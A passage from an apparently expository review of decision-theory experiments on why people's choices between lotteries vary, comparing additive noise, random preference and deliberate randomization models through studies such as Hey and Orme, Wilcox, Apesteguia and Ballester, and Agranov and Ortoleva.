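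The order of a person's answers within one session is less useful for telling the theories apart. Someone who deliberately randomizes might plan to pick A seven times and then B three times, which looks just like a change of mood. She can plan this only if she knows the question will be repeated. And if the experimenter pays her for one randomly drawn answer, choosing A with probability 0.7 each time serves her as well as a plan does, so independent answers are compatible with deliberate randomization.

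Experimenters can repeat a question after other questions without notice (distant repetition) or several times in succession with notice (repetition in a row). Agranov and Ortoleva assume that a randomly drawn utility function lasts through a run of identical questions, and that someone who makes errors does not rethink the question during the run. On these assumptions, only deliberate randomization predicts different answers in a row. They acknowledge that their test would not rule out a random utility model in which tastes change even between consecutive identical questions. A slip of the finger could also produce different answers in a row.

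### Predictions and their assumptions

In the table, "additive noise" means random terms with the same distribution for every option. "Deliberate mixing" means the kind Machina described, with the cautious model as the example.

| Behavior | Additive noise | Random expected utility | Deliberate mixing | Assumptions behind the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a dominated lottery | Sometimes | Never | Never | Noise is equally large for all pairs; otherwise, nobody misreads the options |
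| Picks one option more often after another joins the menu | Never | Never | On some menus | Noise and tastes do not depend on the menu; mixers consider every mixture |
| Has majority choices that form a circle | Never | Possible, if the three probabilities add up to 2 or less | Possible, even above 2 | Tastes differ in more than one respect |
| Picks A over her own 70/30 mixture | More than half the time (56% under softmax) | 70% of the time | Never | She sees the mixture as a single lottery over money; under noise, its utility lies between those of A and B |
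| Changes her answer in a row | Only if the noise is fresh each time | Only if tastes change within the run | Yes | Tastes and judgments last through the run; mixers randomize separately on each question |

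## Statistical models fitted to repeated lottery choices

Economists have mostly compared additive noise with random preferences by asking each person dozens or hundreds of lottery questions, repeating some after other questions, and fitting competing models to the answers. When the same question comes up twice within a short time, people commonly reverse their choice in 15 to 30 percent of cases, a rate that does not by itself favor any theory. Someone who picks A 90 percent of the time reverses in 18 percent of pairs of answers, and someone who picks it 80 percent of the time reverses in 32 percent.

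### Additive noise against random preferences

The best-known data set comes from Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*. Eighty people chose one lottery from each of the same 100 pairs on two separate days. The prizes were £0, £10, £20 and £30, and each pair used three of the four. Hey and Orme fitted expected utility and several more general theories to each person's choices, adding a noise term to each theory. For many participants, they could not show that several of the general theories fitted better than expected utility.

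Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, compared three models of the noise in people's choices, using an experiment that posed every problem twice. The constant-error model, which assumes the same chance of a mistake on every question, did poorly. The additive-noise model implied more choices of dominated lotteries than people made, and the random-preference model could not explain the few they did make.

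One way to repair the random-preference model is to add a tremble, a small chance of answering at random whatever one's preference. In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) fitted various combinations to the answers of two groups of 46 people, who each faced 90 choices. The best-fitting model combined random preferences, a tremble and rank-dependent utility, a theory in which people give probabilities more or less weight than expected utility does. The discussion-paper version (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 1998) also reported that trembles became rarer with experience and that choices moved closer to expected utility. A person's probability of choosing each option can therefore change during an experiment, although most of the fitted models hold it constant.

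Pooling different people's answers requires additional assumptions. *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity* (Ballinger and Wilcox, 1997) tested six restrictions on choice probabilities. Two held up, one for pooled data and one for individuals. But the pooled restriction was powerful only with further assumptions about how people differ, and none of those assumptions held up.

### When more risk aversion means fewer safe choices

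Additive noise causes a different problem when researchers use it to measure risk aversion. Suppose a person must choose between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or $10. Her utility for a sum z is z^(1−r)/(1−r), or ln z when r = 1, and a higher r means more risk aversion. She prefers the gamble if r is below about 0.635 and the $40 if r is above it.

The table shows how often she takes the $40 under the softmax rule with β = 1 and under a random preference model. In the random preference model, she draws a new r for each choice from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, centered on the value in the first column. She takes the $40 whenever the drawn r exceeds 0.635.

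| r | Sure sum as good as the gamble | Utility of $40 minus utility of the gamble | Takes $40, softmax | Takes $40, random preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $55.00 | −15.00 | almost never | 10% |
| 0.5 | $43.31 | −0.51 | 37% | 39% |
| 0.69 | $38.67 | 0.11 | 53% | 54% |
| 0.9 | $33.78 | 0.24 | 56% | 70% |
| 1 | $31.62 | 0.24 | 56% | 77% |
| 1.5 | $23.09 | 0.10 | 52% | 96% |
| 2 | $18.18 | 0.03 | 51% | almost always |
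| 3 | $14.07 | 0.002 | 50% | almost always |

Under softmax, the probability of the safe choice peaks near 56 percent as r rises, then falls back toward 50. A person with r = 3 values the gamble at about $14, yet the model predicts that she will choose it over $40 half the time. An r of 0.69 and an r of 1.5 both give about 52.5 percent, so the two people cannot be distinguished by their answers to this question. With β fixed at 1, no value of r gives 90 percent, and the best-fitting r for someone who takes the $40 that often is about 0.92, however cautious she is.

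The problem arises because the scale of utility depends on r. Going from $10 to $100 adds 90 units of utility when r = 0 but only 0.09 when r = 2, so a β of 1 per unit means very little noise in the first case and almost pure noise in the second.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, proved that the problem is general. They considered pairs of gambles where less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. If independent, identically distributed noise is added to the usual utility formulas, there is always a level of risk aversion (r) beyond which raising r further makes people more likely to choose the riskier gamble. Larger payoffs worsen the problem by moving this level closer to the r at which a person is indifferent. Random preferences avoid the problem because raising r shifts every draw toward the safer option.

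Apesteguia and Ballester then fitted both models to choices that 253 Danish adults had made between gambles with prizes of up to 4,500 kroner. The estimate of r was 0.66 with additive noise and 0.75 with random preferences, which is 14 percent higher. Among the most risk-averse fifth of the sample, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87, a difference of 28 percent. Apesteguia and Ballester call the difference a bias in the additive-noise estimates. Nobody knows these people's true r, but the theory predicts that the additive-noise estimate will be lower and that the gap will grow with risk aversion.

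The estimate of β was 0.275 in the whole sample and about 129 in the most risk-averse fifth, though the second figure is very imprecise. The corresponding parameter of the random preference model rose only from 2.5 to 2.7. Much of the increase in β probably just offsets the shrinking unit of utility, so it does not show that the most risk-averse fifth were hundreds of times more rational than the sample as a whole. When Apesteguia and Ballester kept each model's precision parameter at its whole-sample value, the estimates of r for this fifth were 0.71 in the model with β and 1.92 in the random preference model.

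The same problem arises in theory for impatience, when people choose between smaller payments soon and larger payments later. It matters less in practice because, with the delays experimenters normally use, it appears only at implausibly high discount rates. The two models gave nearly the same yearly discount rates for the Danish sample, 0.27 and 0.26.

### Contextual utility

Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, kept additive noise but changed what it acts on. In his contextual utility model, the person compares the utility gap with the whole range of utility at stake in the pair:

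P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(uA − uB)/(u_max − u_min))],

where u_max and u_min are the utilities of the best and worst outcomes that either lottery can produce. In the example these are $100 and $10. The utility of $40 lies a third of the way up that range when r = 0, 60 percent of the way when r = 1 and 83 percent when r = 2, while the even gamble always lies halfway. With β = 10, the chance of taking the $40 is 16, 74 and 97 percent, so it rises with risk aversion as it should.

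Wilcox borrowed the idea from research on perception. Listeners trying to identify a particular tone confuse it with others more often when the experimenter plays a wider range of tones. With the utility formula used here, his model implies that multiplying every prize by ten leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. If Wilcox is right, experimenters who raise the stakes to make people choose more carefully may gain little. Apesteguia and Ballester object that the model does not solve the problem for gambles with more than three possible outcomes.

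Contextual utility and ordinary additive noise are indistinguishable when every question uses the same three prizes, so Wilcox used Hey and Orme's data, which include several sets of prizes. He first fitted the models to the questions with three sets of prizes. Contextual utility fitted better than additive noise and random preferences, but the difference was not statistically significant. He then fitted the models to only the questions with prizes of £0, £10 and £20 or £0, £10 and £30, and predicted the same people's answers to questions with prizes of £10, £20 and £30. This was a hard test, because people took the safer lottery 76 percent of the time in the questions used for fitting and 38 percent of the time in the questions he predicted. Contextual utility predicted significantly better than the other models, whether he combined it with expected utility or with rank-dependent utility.

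The noise model mattered a great deal for prediction. Wilcox scored each model by its log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives the observed choices a higher probability. Changing the noise model altered the prediction score by up to 113 points, while replacing expected utility with rank-dependent utility improved it by at most 21. These figures exclude a logarithmic variant of softmax that did badly throughout. When he fitted and scored the models on the same answers, the utility theory mattered more. Wilcox (2008) drew a similar conclusion about prediction from five noise models in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*.

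Even a correct model may predict an individual's choices badly. Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, simulated people whose preferences and noise never changed, and estimated each one's parameters from 100 choices. He could expect to explain 60 or 70 percent of the differences between people in how often they chose safely on new questions if he used the true choice probabilities, but barely 10 percent if he used the estimates. Counting a person's safe choices on the old questions worked better than fitting the model that had generated them. Poor predictions from one kind of question to another are therefore weak evidence that risk preferences are unstable.

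### Should safe choices always rise with risk aversion?

Noise models may not need to pass every test set by Wilcox and by Apesteguia and Ballester. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, agree that plain additive noise on expected utility is flawed, but argue that the critics required choice probabilities to rise in cases where that makes no sense.

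Suppose lottery Y pays $10 or $100 with equal chances. Lottery X is the same, except that an even chance of $50 or $150 replaces the $100. The two have the same average, so a person with relative risk aversion r = 0 is indifferent. With r = 0.7, she values Y at about $2.40 more than X. With r = 3, she values Y at only 8 cents more, because she cares about little except the risk of ending up with $10, which is the same in both lotteries. It seems reasonable that her choices at r = 3 should be close to 50/50.

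A random preference model cannot produce that result if her r varies only a little around 3, because she prefers Y on every draw. In this model, her choice depends on which lottery she prefers but not on how strongly she prefers it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether strength of preference should affect choice.

Keffert and Schweizer require safe choices to become more likely as risk aversion rises only where the money value of the safer option's advantage rises too. This requirement covers choices between a gamble and a sure sum, including the $40 example, so plain softmax still fails. Their own model measures in money how far each option falls short of the best one and adds noise to that amount. With one common utility formula, where a person's attitude to a gamble does not depend on her wealth, this is the same as adding noise to each lottery's certainty equivalent, as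 some economists already did. With the formula that uses r, adding noise to certainty equivalents fails badly even on some standard lotteries.

They also returned to the Danish data and estimated r for each person. When they assumed that plain additive noise had the same strength for everyone, the estimates fell in a narrow range. When they let the noise level vary by person, the estimates mostly agreed with those from their own model and from random preferences. The flaw in additive noise therefore distorts estimates most when researchers let risk aversion differ between people but assign everyone the same β.

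### Noise mistaken for preference

Bhatia and Loomes (2017) argue in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* that models need both varying preferences and errors, because neither alone fits how often people choose dominated lotteries. When both are present, the option a person chooses more often can be a poor guide to what they usually prefer.

In their example, a person chooses between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The utility of a sum z is z^α, so she prefers the sure $5 when α is below 1. On each occasion she draws α uniformly from 0.4 to 1.4, so she prefers the $5 on 60 percent of occasions. She then chooses by the softmax rule with β = 1. When α is 1.4, the gamble is better by about 3 units of utility and she takes it 95 percent of the time. When α is 0.4, the $5 is better by only 0.65 units and she takes it 66 percent of the time. Overall, she takes the gamble slightly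 more than half the time, even though she prefers the $5 on most occasions.

Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. Bhatia and Loomes imagine a man who takes the gamble 53 percent of the time and a woman who takes it 47 percent of the time. If his preferences vary as in the example and hers do not, his average α is about 0.90 and hers about 0.95, so he is more risk averse even though he takes the gamble more often.

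### The common ratio dispute

Because choices are noisy, researchers are also arguing again about whether people violate expected utility. Suppose A pays $8 for sure and B pays $10 with probability 0.8. Dividing both chances of winning by four gives C, a 25 percent chance of $8, and D, a 20 percent chance of $10. Under expected utility, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D, because the division shrinks the difference between the expected utilities without reversing it. Experimenters have often found that people choose A over B but D over C, a pattern called the common ratio effect.

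Additive noise alone can produce some of this. If a person picks A over B 70 percent of the time under the softmax rule, β times the utility gap is 0.85. Dividing that by four gives 0.21, so she picks C over D only 55 percent of the time. Under random expected utility, she still picks C over D 70 percent of the time, because the division does not change which lottery any drawn utility function favors.

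McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argued in 2024 that comparing choice frequencies is therefore biased against expected utility. They instead asked people what sure sum was as good as B, and what sum paid with a 25 percent chance was as good as D. Under expected utility the two sums should be equal. They found no systematic common ratio effect, although 78 percent of the 143 studies in a recent survey had shown evidence consistent with it.

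Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations can be biased too. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of money and B is worth $6.40 to her. If noise raises or lowers the utility of her answer by 0.25 with equal probability, her average valuation is $6.46. The smaller chances in the second question give the same noise four times the effect, and her average valuation becomes $7.40. The averages differ even though, apart from the noise, she follows expected utility. They prove that, under assumptions that include additive noise, a very wide range of average valuations is compatible with expected utility.

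They propose to count a common ratio effect only when the majority choice switches from A to D. The woman whose choices went from 70 to 55 percent would not count. By this stricter test, 41 percent of the 143 studies show the effect and 7 percent show the reverse. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse each occur in 10 percent of cases. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the lower figure partly to the choice of prizes and probabilities, since earlier experimenters had mostly tested a narrow range in which the effect is likely to appear. It is therefore still unclear how common the effect is across all lotteries.

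A switch of majority is strong evidence but not proof. Bhatia and Loomes show that it can arise when a person weighs probabilities correctly on average, if her weighting varies between occasions and she also makes softmax errors. However, Loomes and Pogrebna (2014), in *Testing for independence while allowing for probabilistic choice*, found that adding random noise to a theory like expected utility could not explain most individuals' departures from it.

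### Circular choices, slips and changed preferences

Random preferences can also produce circular choices like those Tversky found, as long as the probabilities of the three majority choices add up to no more than 2. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies, and concluded that many of the data sets are consistent with rankings that never go in a circle. With twenty answers per pair, as in Tversky's experiment, the sum of three observed frequencies has a standard error of about 0.18, so a person whose true sum is 2 could easily have an observed sum of 2.2.

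The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that choice frequencies can also hide circular preferences. Someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and have the opposite three preferences on the other half. She would pick each option half the time in every pair, so the sum would be 1.5 and she would pass the test, although she never has a consistent ranking.

Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses repeated questions to separate errors from changes in preference. People answer each question twice in a session, with other questions in between, and again in later sessions. The model assumes that a person's true preference stays the same within a session but may change between sessions, and that each answer has probability e of being a slip, independently of the others. Two answers in one session then differ only if exactly one is a slip, which has probability 2e(1 − e).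 If 18 percent of these pairs differ, e is 10 percent, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Three people who all pick A 70 percent of the time can show quite different patterns of choice in such an experiment. The last column assumes that each session's preference is independent of the previous session's.

| Person | A both times in a session | B both times in a session | Different answers within a session | Different answers across sessions |
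|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers A, slips 30% of the time | 49% | 9% | 42% | 42% |
| Prefers A in 75% of sessions, slips 10% of the time | 61% | 21% | 18% | 42% |
| Prefers A in 70% of sessions, never slips | 70% | 30% | 0% | 42% |

The design can also identify the person with circular preferences. If she slips 10 percent of the time and answers all three questions twice in a session, she gives the same circular answers both times in 53 percent of sessions. Someone with a consistent ranking and the same slip rate does so in less than 1 percent.

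The estimates depend on the assumption that slips are independent. If a person remembers her earlier answer and repeats it, slips look rarer than they are. If her preference changes during a session, they look more common. Deliberate randomization causes a larger problem. A person who wants a 70/30 mixture and randomizes separately on every question produces exactly the first row of the table, and the model counts 30 percent of her answers as slips.

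Comparisons of additive noise with random preferences did not settle this either, because they generally left out deliberate randomization. Wilcox set aside Machina's theory of deliberate randomization, saying that the evidence, though scant, was not promising. Much of the evidence that has since revived the theory comes from experiments that present the same choice several times in a row.

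## Experiments that repeat a question in a row or offer a coin flip

If people's tastes and misjudgments stay the same while they answer one question several times in a row, only those who want to randomize should vary their answers. Agranov and Ortoleva built an experiment on this assumption, and most of their participants varied their answers.

### Three times in a row

Eighty undergraduates at UCLA chose between lotteries with four equally likely payoffs, stated in tokens worth 5 cents each. In three of the ten pairs, one lottery dominated the other. In three "easy" pairs, one lottery was clearly better without dominating, such as 100 tokens for sure against a lottery that paid 20, 20, 20 or 101. The four "hard" pairs had no obvious winner. In one of them, the first lottery paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56.

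In the first part, each pair came up three times with other questions in between. It came up a fourth time with the extra option of paying one token to have the computer flip a coin to decide between the lotteries. Participants knew from the instructions that some questions might recur, but not which ones. Later they saw seven of the pairs again, including all four hard ones, this time knowing that each question would come three times in a row. Only one of these 61 questions, picked at random, counted for payment. The table gives the share of participants who did each thing at least once.

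| Pairs | Varied their answers, spread out | Varied their answers, in a row | Paid for a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery dominated | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| Easy | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| Hard | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Any pair | 90% | 71% | 29% |

Participants had four chances to vary, one for each hard pair, so the rates for a single pair are much lower. They average 46 percent when the questions were spread out and 41 percent when they came in a row. If someone picks one option with probability p, the chance that their three answers are not all the same is 3p(1 − p). A rate of 41 percent would arise if everyone picked one option about 84 percent of the time, or if two thirds of participants picked one option 70 percent of the time and the rest never varied.

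If passing moods had caused most of the variation in the first part, the drop from 46 to 41 percent should have been much larger. Still, 23 percent of participants varied their answers only when the questions were spread out, as one would expect of people with changing moods or occasional errors. Another 61 percent varied in both parts, and 6 percent never did.

Response times also suggest that people did not start afresh with each repetition. When a hard pair was repeated in a row, the median time was 7 seconds for the first answer and 2 seconds for each of the next two. Two seconds is about as long as it takes to move the mouse, and no longer than people took on repeated pairs in which one lottery dominated the other. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, reply that participants usually speed up during an experiment and need less time to read lotteries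 they have just seen, and that the brain may evaluate familiar options anew each time, with new noise. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that their test cannot rule out new noise of this kind.

The coin helps a little in telling these explanations apart. Someone who follows random expected utility never wants a mixture, even a free one, and even if they draw a new utility function every second. So the 29 percent of participants who paid for the coin at least once in ten opportunities did something that random expected utility rules out. Additive noise does not rule it out, since the coin could have a random term of its own. The other 71 percent may not have wanted to randomize, or they may have seen no point in paying 5 cents for something they could do in their heads.

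At the end, Agranov and Ortoleva asked the participants why they had given different answers when the same question was repeated in a row. Two research assistants who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the replies, and they agreed on 52 of the people who had varied their answers. Of these, 41 said they had done it on purpose, 6 said they had changed their minds and 1 said the options seemed equally good. Nobody described it as a mistake. About 70 percent of those who said they did it on purpose mentioned hedging or the different risks of the two lotteries, and 40 to 48 percent, depending on which assistant sorted the replies, mentioned trying to earn more.

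One participant wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options." Varying choices doesn't do this when only one question is paid, because a mixture never has a higher expected value than the better of its two lotteries. Some people may therefore have randomized deliberately because they misunderstood its effect. Participants also gave these explanations after the fact, and their pay didn't depend on them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite psychology research showing that people often don't know the real causes of their behavior and give a plausible reason when asked.

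Agranov and Ortoleva ran three follow-ups in which people answered a single question three times in a row. In the first, 26 Caltech students faced one of the hard pairs with tokens worth 50 cents, so they could win $45. Half of them varied their answers. In the second, 47 students chose between $12 today plus $10 in two weeks and $3 today plus $22 in two weeks, and 34 percent varied. In the third, 57 students could either give $13 each to themselves and two others, or take $17 and give the others $27 and $1. Of these students, 42 percent varied. The last two questions involved no dice, so misread probabilities cannot explain the variation there. However, only some of the students in those two groups were paid for their choices.

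### Are hard questions just close ones?

Agranov and Ortoleva saw the concentration of inconsistent answers in hard questions as evidence against models in which people choose less consistently as the utility gap between the options narrows. In their regressions, whether a question was classed as "hard" strongly predicted inconsistent answers, and the size of the utility gap usually added no predictive power.

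Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that these regressions could not separate the two. The lotteries differ in expected value by 0 to 7.25 tokens (at most 36 cents) in the hard pairs and by 15 to 59.75 tokens (75 cents to $2.99) in the easy pairs. (Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give both ranges in dollars, but the original figures are in tokens.) No hard or easy pair has a difference between these two ranges, so "hard" may only mean "close in expected value".

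This probably resulted from how Agranov and Ortoleva chose the pairs. They used a pilot experiment to look for easy questions, which people answered quickly and mostly in the same way, and hard questions, which people answered slowly and with an even split. People tend to be slow and divided when two options are nearly equal in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues later ran an experiment with thirty new pairs to fill the gap, and found that people varied their answers more when the estimated utilities were closer.

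The criticism works for the hard and easy pairs but not for the dominated ones. One question offered 103 tokens for sure or 98 tokens for sure, a gap of 5, and nobody varied their answer. One of the hard pairs had a gap of 5.5, and 45 percent varied. Another dominated lottery was half a token worse on average, or 2.5 cents, and 6 percent varied. Under a softmax rule with a single β, people would be least consistent on that last pair. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for additive noise. A question seems to be hard when the two options are close in value and each is better in some respect.

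Participants varied their answers to the hard questions but not to the others. A person who hedges would do the same, so this pattern doesn't make deliberate randomization more or less likely. The better evidence for a wish to randomize comes from experiments that repeat a question in a row or offer a coin flip. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes choose to randomize when an experimenter makes the possibility obvious, but they doubt that the same wish explains why people vary their answers when they don't know that a question will be repeated.

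### Free coins and university applications

In *Flipping a Coin* (2018), Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker asked people to choose twice from the same options and let chance determine which choice counted. Agranov and Ortoleva report in their overview that 28 percent chose differently the second time. This rate is much lower than the one for the hard pairs, where people had more opportunity to vary because they answered three times. Someone who picks one option with probability p gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), so 28 percent would arise if everyone picked one option about 83 percent of the time. The corresponding figure for the hard pairs was 84 percent.

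In another of their experiments, people could leave the choice to a free coin flip, and 53 percent did. The 28 and 53 percent figures are compatible, although Alós-Ferrer and colleagues see the difference as a sign that varied answers and coin flips are not the same thing. If 53 percent of people want an even chance of each option and toss a mental coin at every question, half of them, or about 27 percent of all participants, would give two different answers. This assumes that they toss again each time instead of planning to pick each option once, and that the two groups faced similar choices.

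Dwenger and her coauthors suggest that people dislike being responsible for a decision that may turn out badly, and that a coin takes away some of that responsibility. If so, a person might prefer flipping a coin to choosing each option half the time herself, which would be another reason the coin is more popular than varied answers.

Contradictory choices also occur outside the laboratory. Applicants to German medical schools had to submit several rankings of universities, only one of which would count. Fourteen percent submitted rankings that disagreed with each other, though they had no strategic reason to. The stakes were far higher than in laboratory experiments, and since applicants submitted all their rankings at once, a change of mood is an unlikely explanation. But some of them may have wrongly believed that a different order would improve their chances in one part of the procedure.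 The rankings alone can't show whether an applicant was hedging or had misunderstood the rules.

Two other field studies let people use real randomizing devices. According to Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, Zhang and Zhong (2020) found that potential donors gave 20 percent more when they could flip a coin to decide which charity would get the money. Steven Levitt (2021) offered people a coin flip to settle difficult personal decisions, and they tended to follow the result. People in both studies were willing to let chance decide, but they faced each choice only once, so the studies don't show whether they would also vary their answers to a repeated question.

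How many people randomize depends heavily on what the experimenter offers. Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013) had people choose between €7.50 for themselves alone, €5 each for themselves and someone else, and a coin flip between the two. About a third chose the coin flip, compared with 6 percent when both options benefited only the chooser. Permana (2020) offered a random draw under the label "I am not sure what to choose", and people picked it less than 10 percent of the time, perhaps because few people like to admit that they are unsure. So we can't treat either the 29 percent who paid for a coin or the 53 percent who took a free one as the share of people who like to randomize.

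### Choosing the probability

A coin flip lets people mix two options only in equal proportions. In *Revealing a Preference for Mixtures* (2022), Paul Feldman and John Rehbeck let people choose from a range of mixtures of two lotteries and added a second step after each choice to make them think it over. Ninety-five percent of participants chose a mixture at least once, and about 45 percent of all choices were mixtures.

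Feldman and Rehbeck also asked the same people some of the questions several times in a row, telling them in advance that the questions would repeat. The probabilities people chose when they could mix two lotteries correlated with how often they picked each lottery in the repeated questions, at 0.33 for one pair of lotteries and 0.42 for another. Agranov and Ortoleva describe this as high consistency. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues respond that much of the correlation comes from people who wanted one lottery for certain and then picked it every time. Those people's choices don't show whether people who want a mixture vary their answers to get it.

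A test with three answers could not have shown a close match anyway. Suppose someone wants to choose A 70 percent of the time and randomizes separately on each question. She has only a 44 percent chance of picking A exactly twice, the closest possible split, and a 34 percent chance of picking it all three times, which would look as if she did not want to mix. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also doubt the method because, in other experiments where people used sliders to choose from a range, most consistently picked dominated allocations. Some participants may therefore not have understood what they were choosing.

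In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva adapted a price list, a standard tool for measuring risk aversion. Each row offers a different sure sum against the same lottery, here an even chance of $20 or nothing. Normally people must pick one side in each row, and the row where they switch to the sure sum shows roughly what the lottery is worth to them. Agranov and Ortoleva instead let people choose the probability of getting each side. More than three quarters chose to randomize over a range of rows, and the average range ran from a sure $5.30 to a sure $12.

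For most participants the range extended past $10, the lottery's expected value. Such a person, offered a sure $11, still wanted some chance of getting the lottery instead. The width of the range also affects estimates of risk aversion. With the utility formula z^(1−r)/(1−r), someone who values the lottery at $5.30 has an r of about 0.48 and is clearly risk averse, while someone who values it at $12 has an r of about −0.36 and likes risk. If a person would rather mix anywhere between those two sums, an ordinary price list forces her to pick one switching point, and the researcher treats that arbitrary point as her preference.

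Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that such ranges may reflect an imprecise idea of what the lottery is worth rather than a taste for mixing, and note that Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge this. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber found sizable ranges when they asked people to mark the sums they felt uncertain about, though the answers did not affect payment. But in *Ranges of Randomization* people's answers affected their chances of getting each option. Someone unsure of a lottery's value could still have picked one side in every row. Most people chose not to, so uncertainty seems at least to go along with a willingness to randomize.

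### Twenty choices on one screen

In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen asked whether the same people randomize in different situations. They had 84 students at Ohio State University make the same choice twenty times on one screen. The experimenters drew a numbered ball for each choice, then rolled a die to determine which choice would pay. They counted someone as mixing if she didn't pick the same option at least 18 times.

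In some questions, people chose between $15 for sure and a bet that paid $25 with a probability between 55 and 80 percent and $5 otherwise. In others, they chose which side of a draw to bet on. One bet might pay $25 on balls 1 to 14 and $5 on balls 15 to 20, while the other paid the reverse. The first bet wins 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, so the second is dominated. A person who bets on the more likely side all twenty times expects to earn $19. If she bets on that side fourteen times and the other side six times, she wins with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 and expects to earn $16.60.

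Psychologists call this habit probability matching because people bet on each outcome about as often as it occurs. In the experiment, 64 percent of participants mixed their bets on at least one such question. When the likelier side won 55 percent of the time, those who mixed bet on it an average of 11.6 times out of 20, and when it won 80 percent of the time, they bet on it 15.5 times. Exact matching would be 11 and 16. Across all questions of this type, people who mixed had expected earnings of $17.14, compared with $18.35 for those who did not.

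The participants also played two simple games, one of them against opponents whose past moves they knew. Fifty-two percent of participants mixed in every kind of task, including the questions where mixing could only lower their earnings, and 17 percent never mixed. Agranov and colleagues conclude that randomizing is a personal trait. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that some people's evaluations may instead be noisier than others' in every task. They also note that people mixed less when one option was much better, which any model with softmax-style noise predicts.

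People often mix over dominated bets, which is surprising because hardly anyone in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment varied their answers when one lottery dominated. The difference may be that the better lottery in their experiment paid at least as much on every face of the die, which is easy to see. In the betting questions, the worse bet wins whenever the better one loses, so people have some reason to fear missing out. The cautious model of deliberate randomization rules out mixing in both cases, so it cannot explain probability matching.

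#### Beliefs about luck and fear of regret

After several low-numbered balls, some people bet on a high one because they believe it is due. Others may reason that a side with a 70 percent chance will win about fourteen times in twenty, so they bet on it fourteen times, even though they can't tell which fourteen. To test such explanations, Agranov and colleagues ran the experiment again with 84 new students and drew a single ball for all twenty choices. The likelier side would now win on all twenty choices or none, so neither belief gives any reason to vary. People mixed about as much as before, with 45 percent mixing in every kind of task and 13 percent in none.

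Regret could explain mixing in this second version, where one ball settles all twenty bets. If someone bets on the likelier side every time and the ball goes against her, she has made twenty mistakes. If twenty mistakes feel more than twice as bad as ten, she may want to place a few bets on the other side. But when each bet has its own ball, betting on the less likely side only raises the number of mistakes she can expect, so she should never do it. Since people mixed equally often in both versions, this kind of regret cannot explain the mixing in both.

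#### One choice at a time

Participants might also be treating the twenty choices as a portfolio, although only one of them pays. In a further experiment with 93 students, Agranov and colleagues presented the choices one by one. After each choice, participants learned whether it was the one that could pay, and if it was, the question ended. They therefore made each choice knowing that their earlier answers no longer mattered.

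This reduced the share who mixed over dominated bets from 64 to 41 percent. When the same people went back to twenty choices on one screen, the share was 45 percent, so many seem to have learned that mixing was a mistake. Part of the probability matching therefore came from failing to consider each choice on its own, and people gave it up once the procedure made them do so. But the share who mixed between the risky bet and the sure $15 did not fall, so that mixing had a different cause.

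Noise could still explain these results, because a person whose evaluation of the two options fluctuates from one choice to the next would also vary when the choices come one at a time. Agranov and colleagues reject this explanation because they find it implausible that tastes would change between identical choices seconds apart, and because most participants said that they randomized consciously. In a final round, where each question came up only once, between 91 and 99 percent of people picked the better bet, depending on the probabilities. Under simple noise, people should pick the worse bet as often when they face a question once as when they face it twenty times, but they picked it less often when they faced it once.

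That comparison is also hard to explain as deliberate randomization. Someone who wants a 70/30 mixture of two options should want it just as much when she chooses only once, and she could randomize in her head to get it. The repetition itself seems to encourage some people to spread their answers. However, by the final round the participants had already had a lesson in treating choices separately.

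#### Pleasing the experimenter

Repeating a question may also suggest that the experimenter wants different answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues raise this concern about the questions that Agranov and Ortoleva repeated in a row, where announcing the repetition made it obvious that people could give different answers.

Agranov and colleagues tested online whether people mix their choices to please the researchers. They repeated the twenty-choice experiment with 82 participants, and for another 78 they added a sentence in bold red type saying that it would be a favor to the researchers to pick the same bet every time. In earlier research by Jonathan de Quidt and others, requests of this kind had shifted behavior in all eleven tasks tried, by 0.6 standard deviations on average. In this experiment, the request made no significant difference on any of the four questions. Even when the better bet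 won 80 percent of the time, a substantial minority of the people who saw the request still mixed (95 percent confidence interval, 19 to 38 percent).

With about 80 people in each group, the test could have missed a small effect. It also used choices on a single screen, so it is only indirect evidence about questions asked one after another. But if people mixed mainly to please the researchers, asking them directly not to mix should have had a visible effect.

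#### What kind of preference would fit

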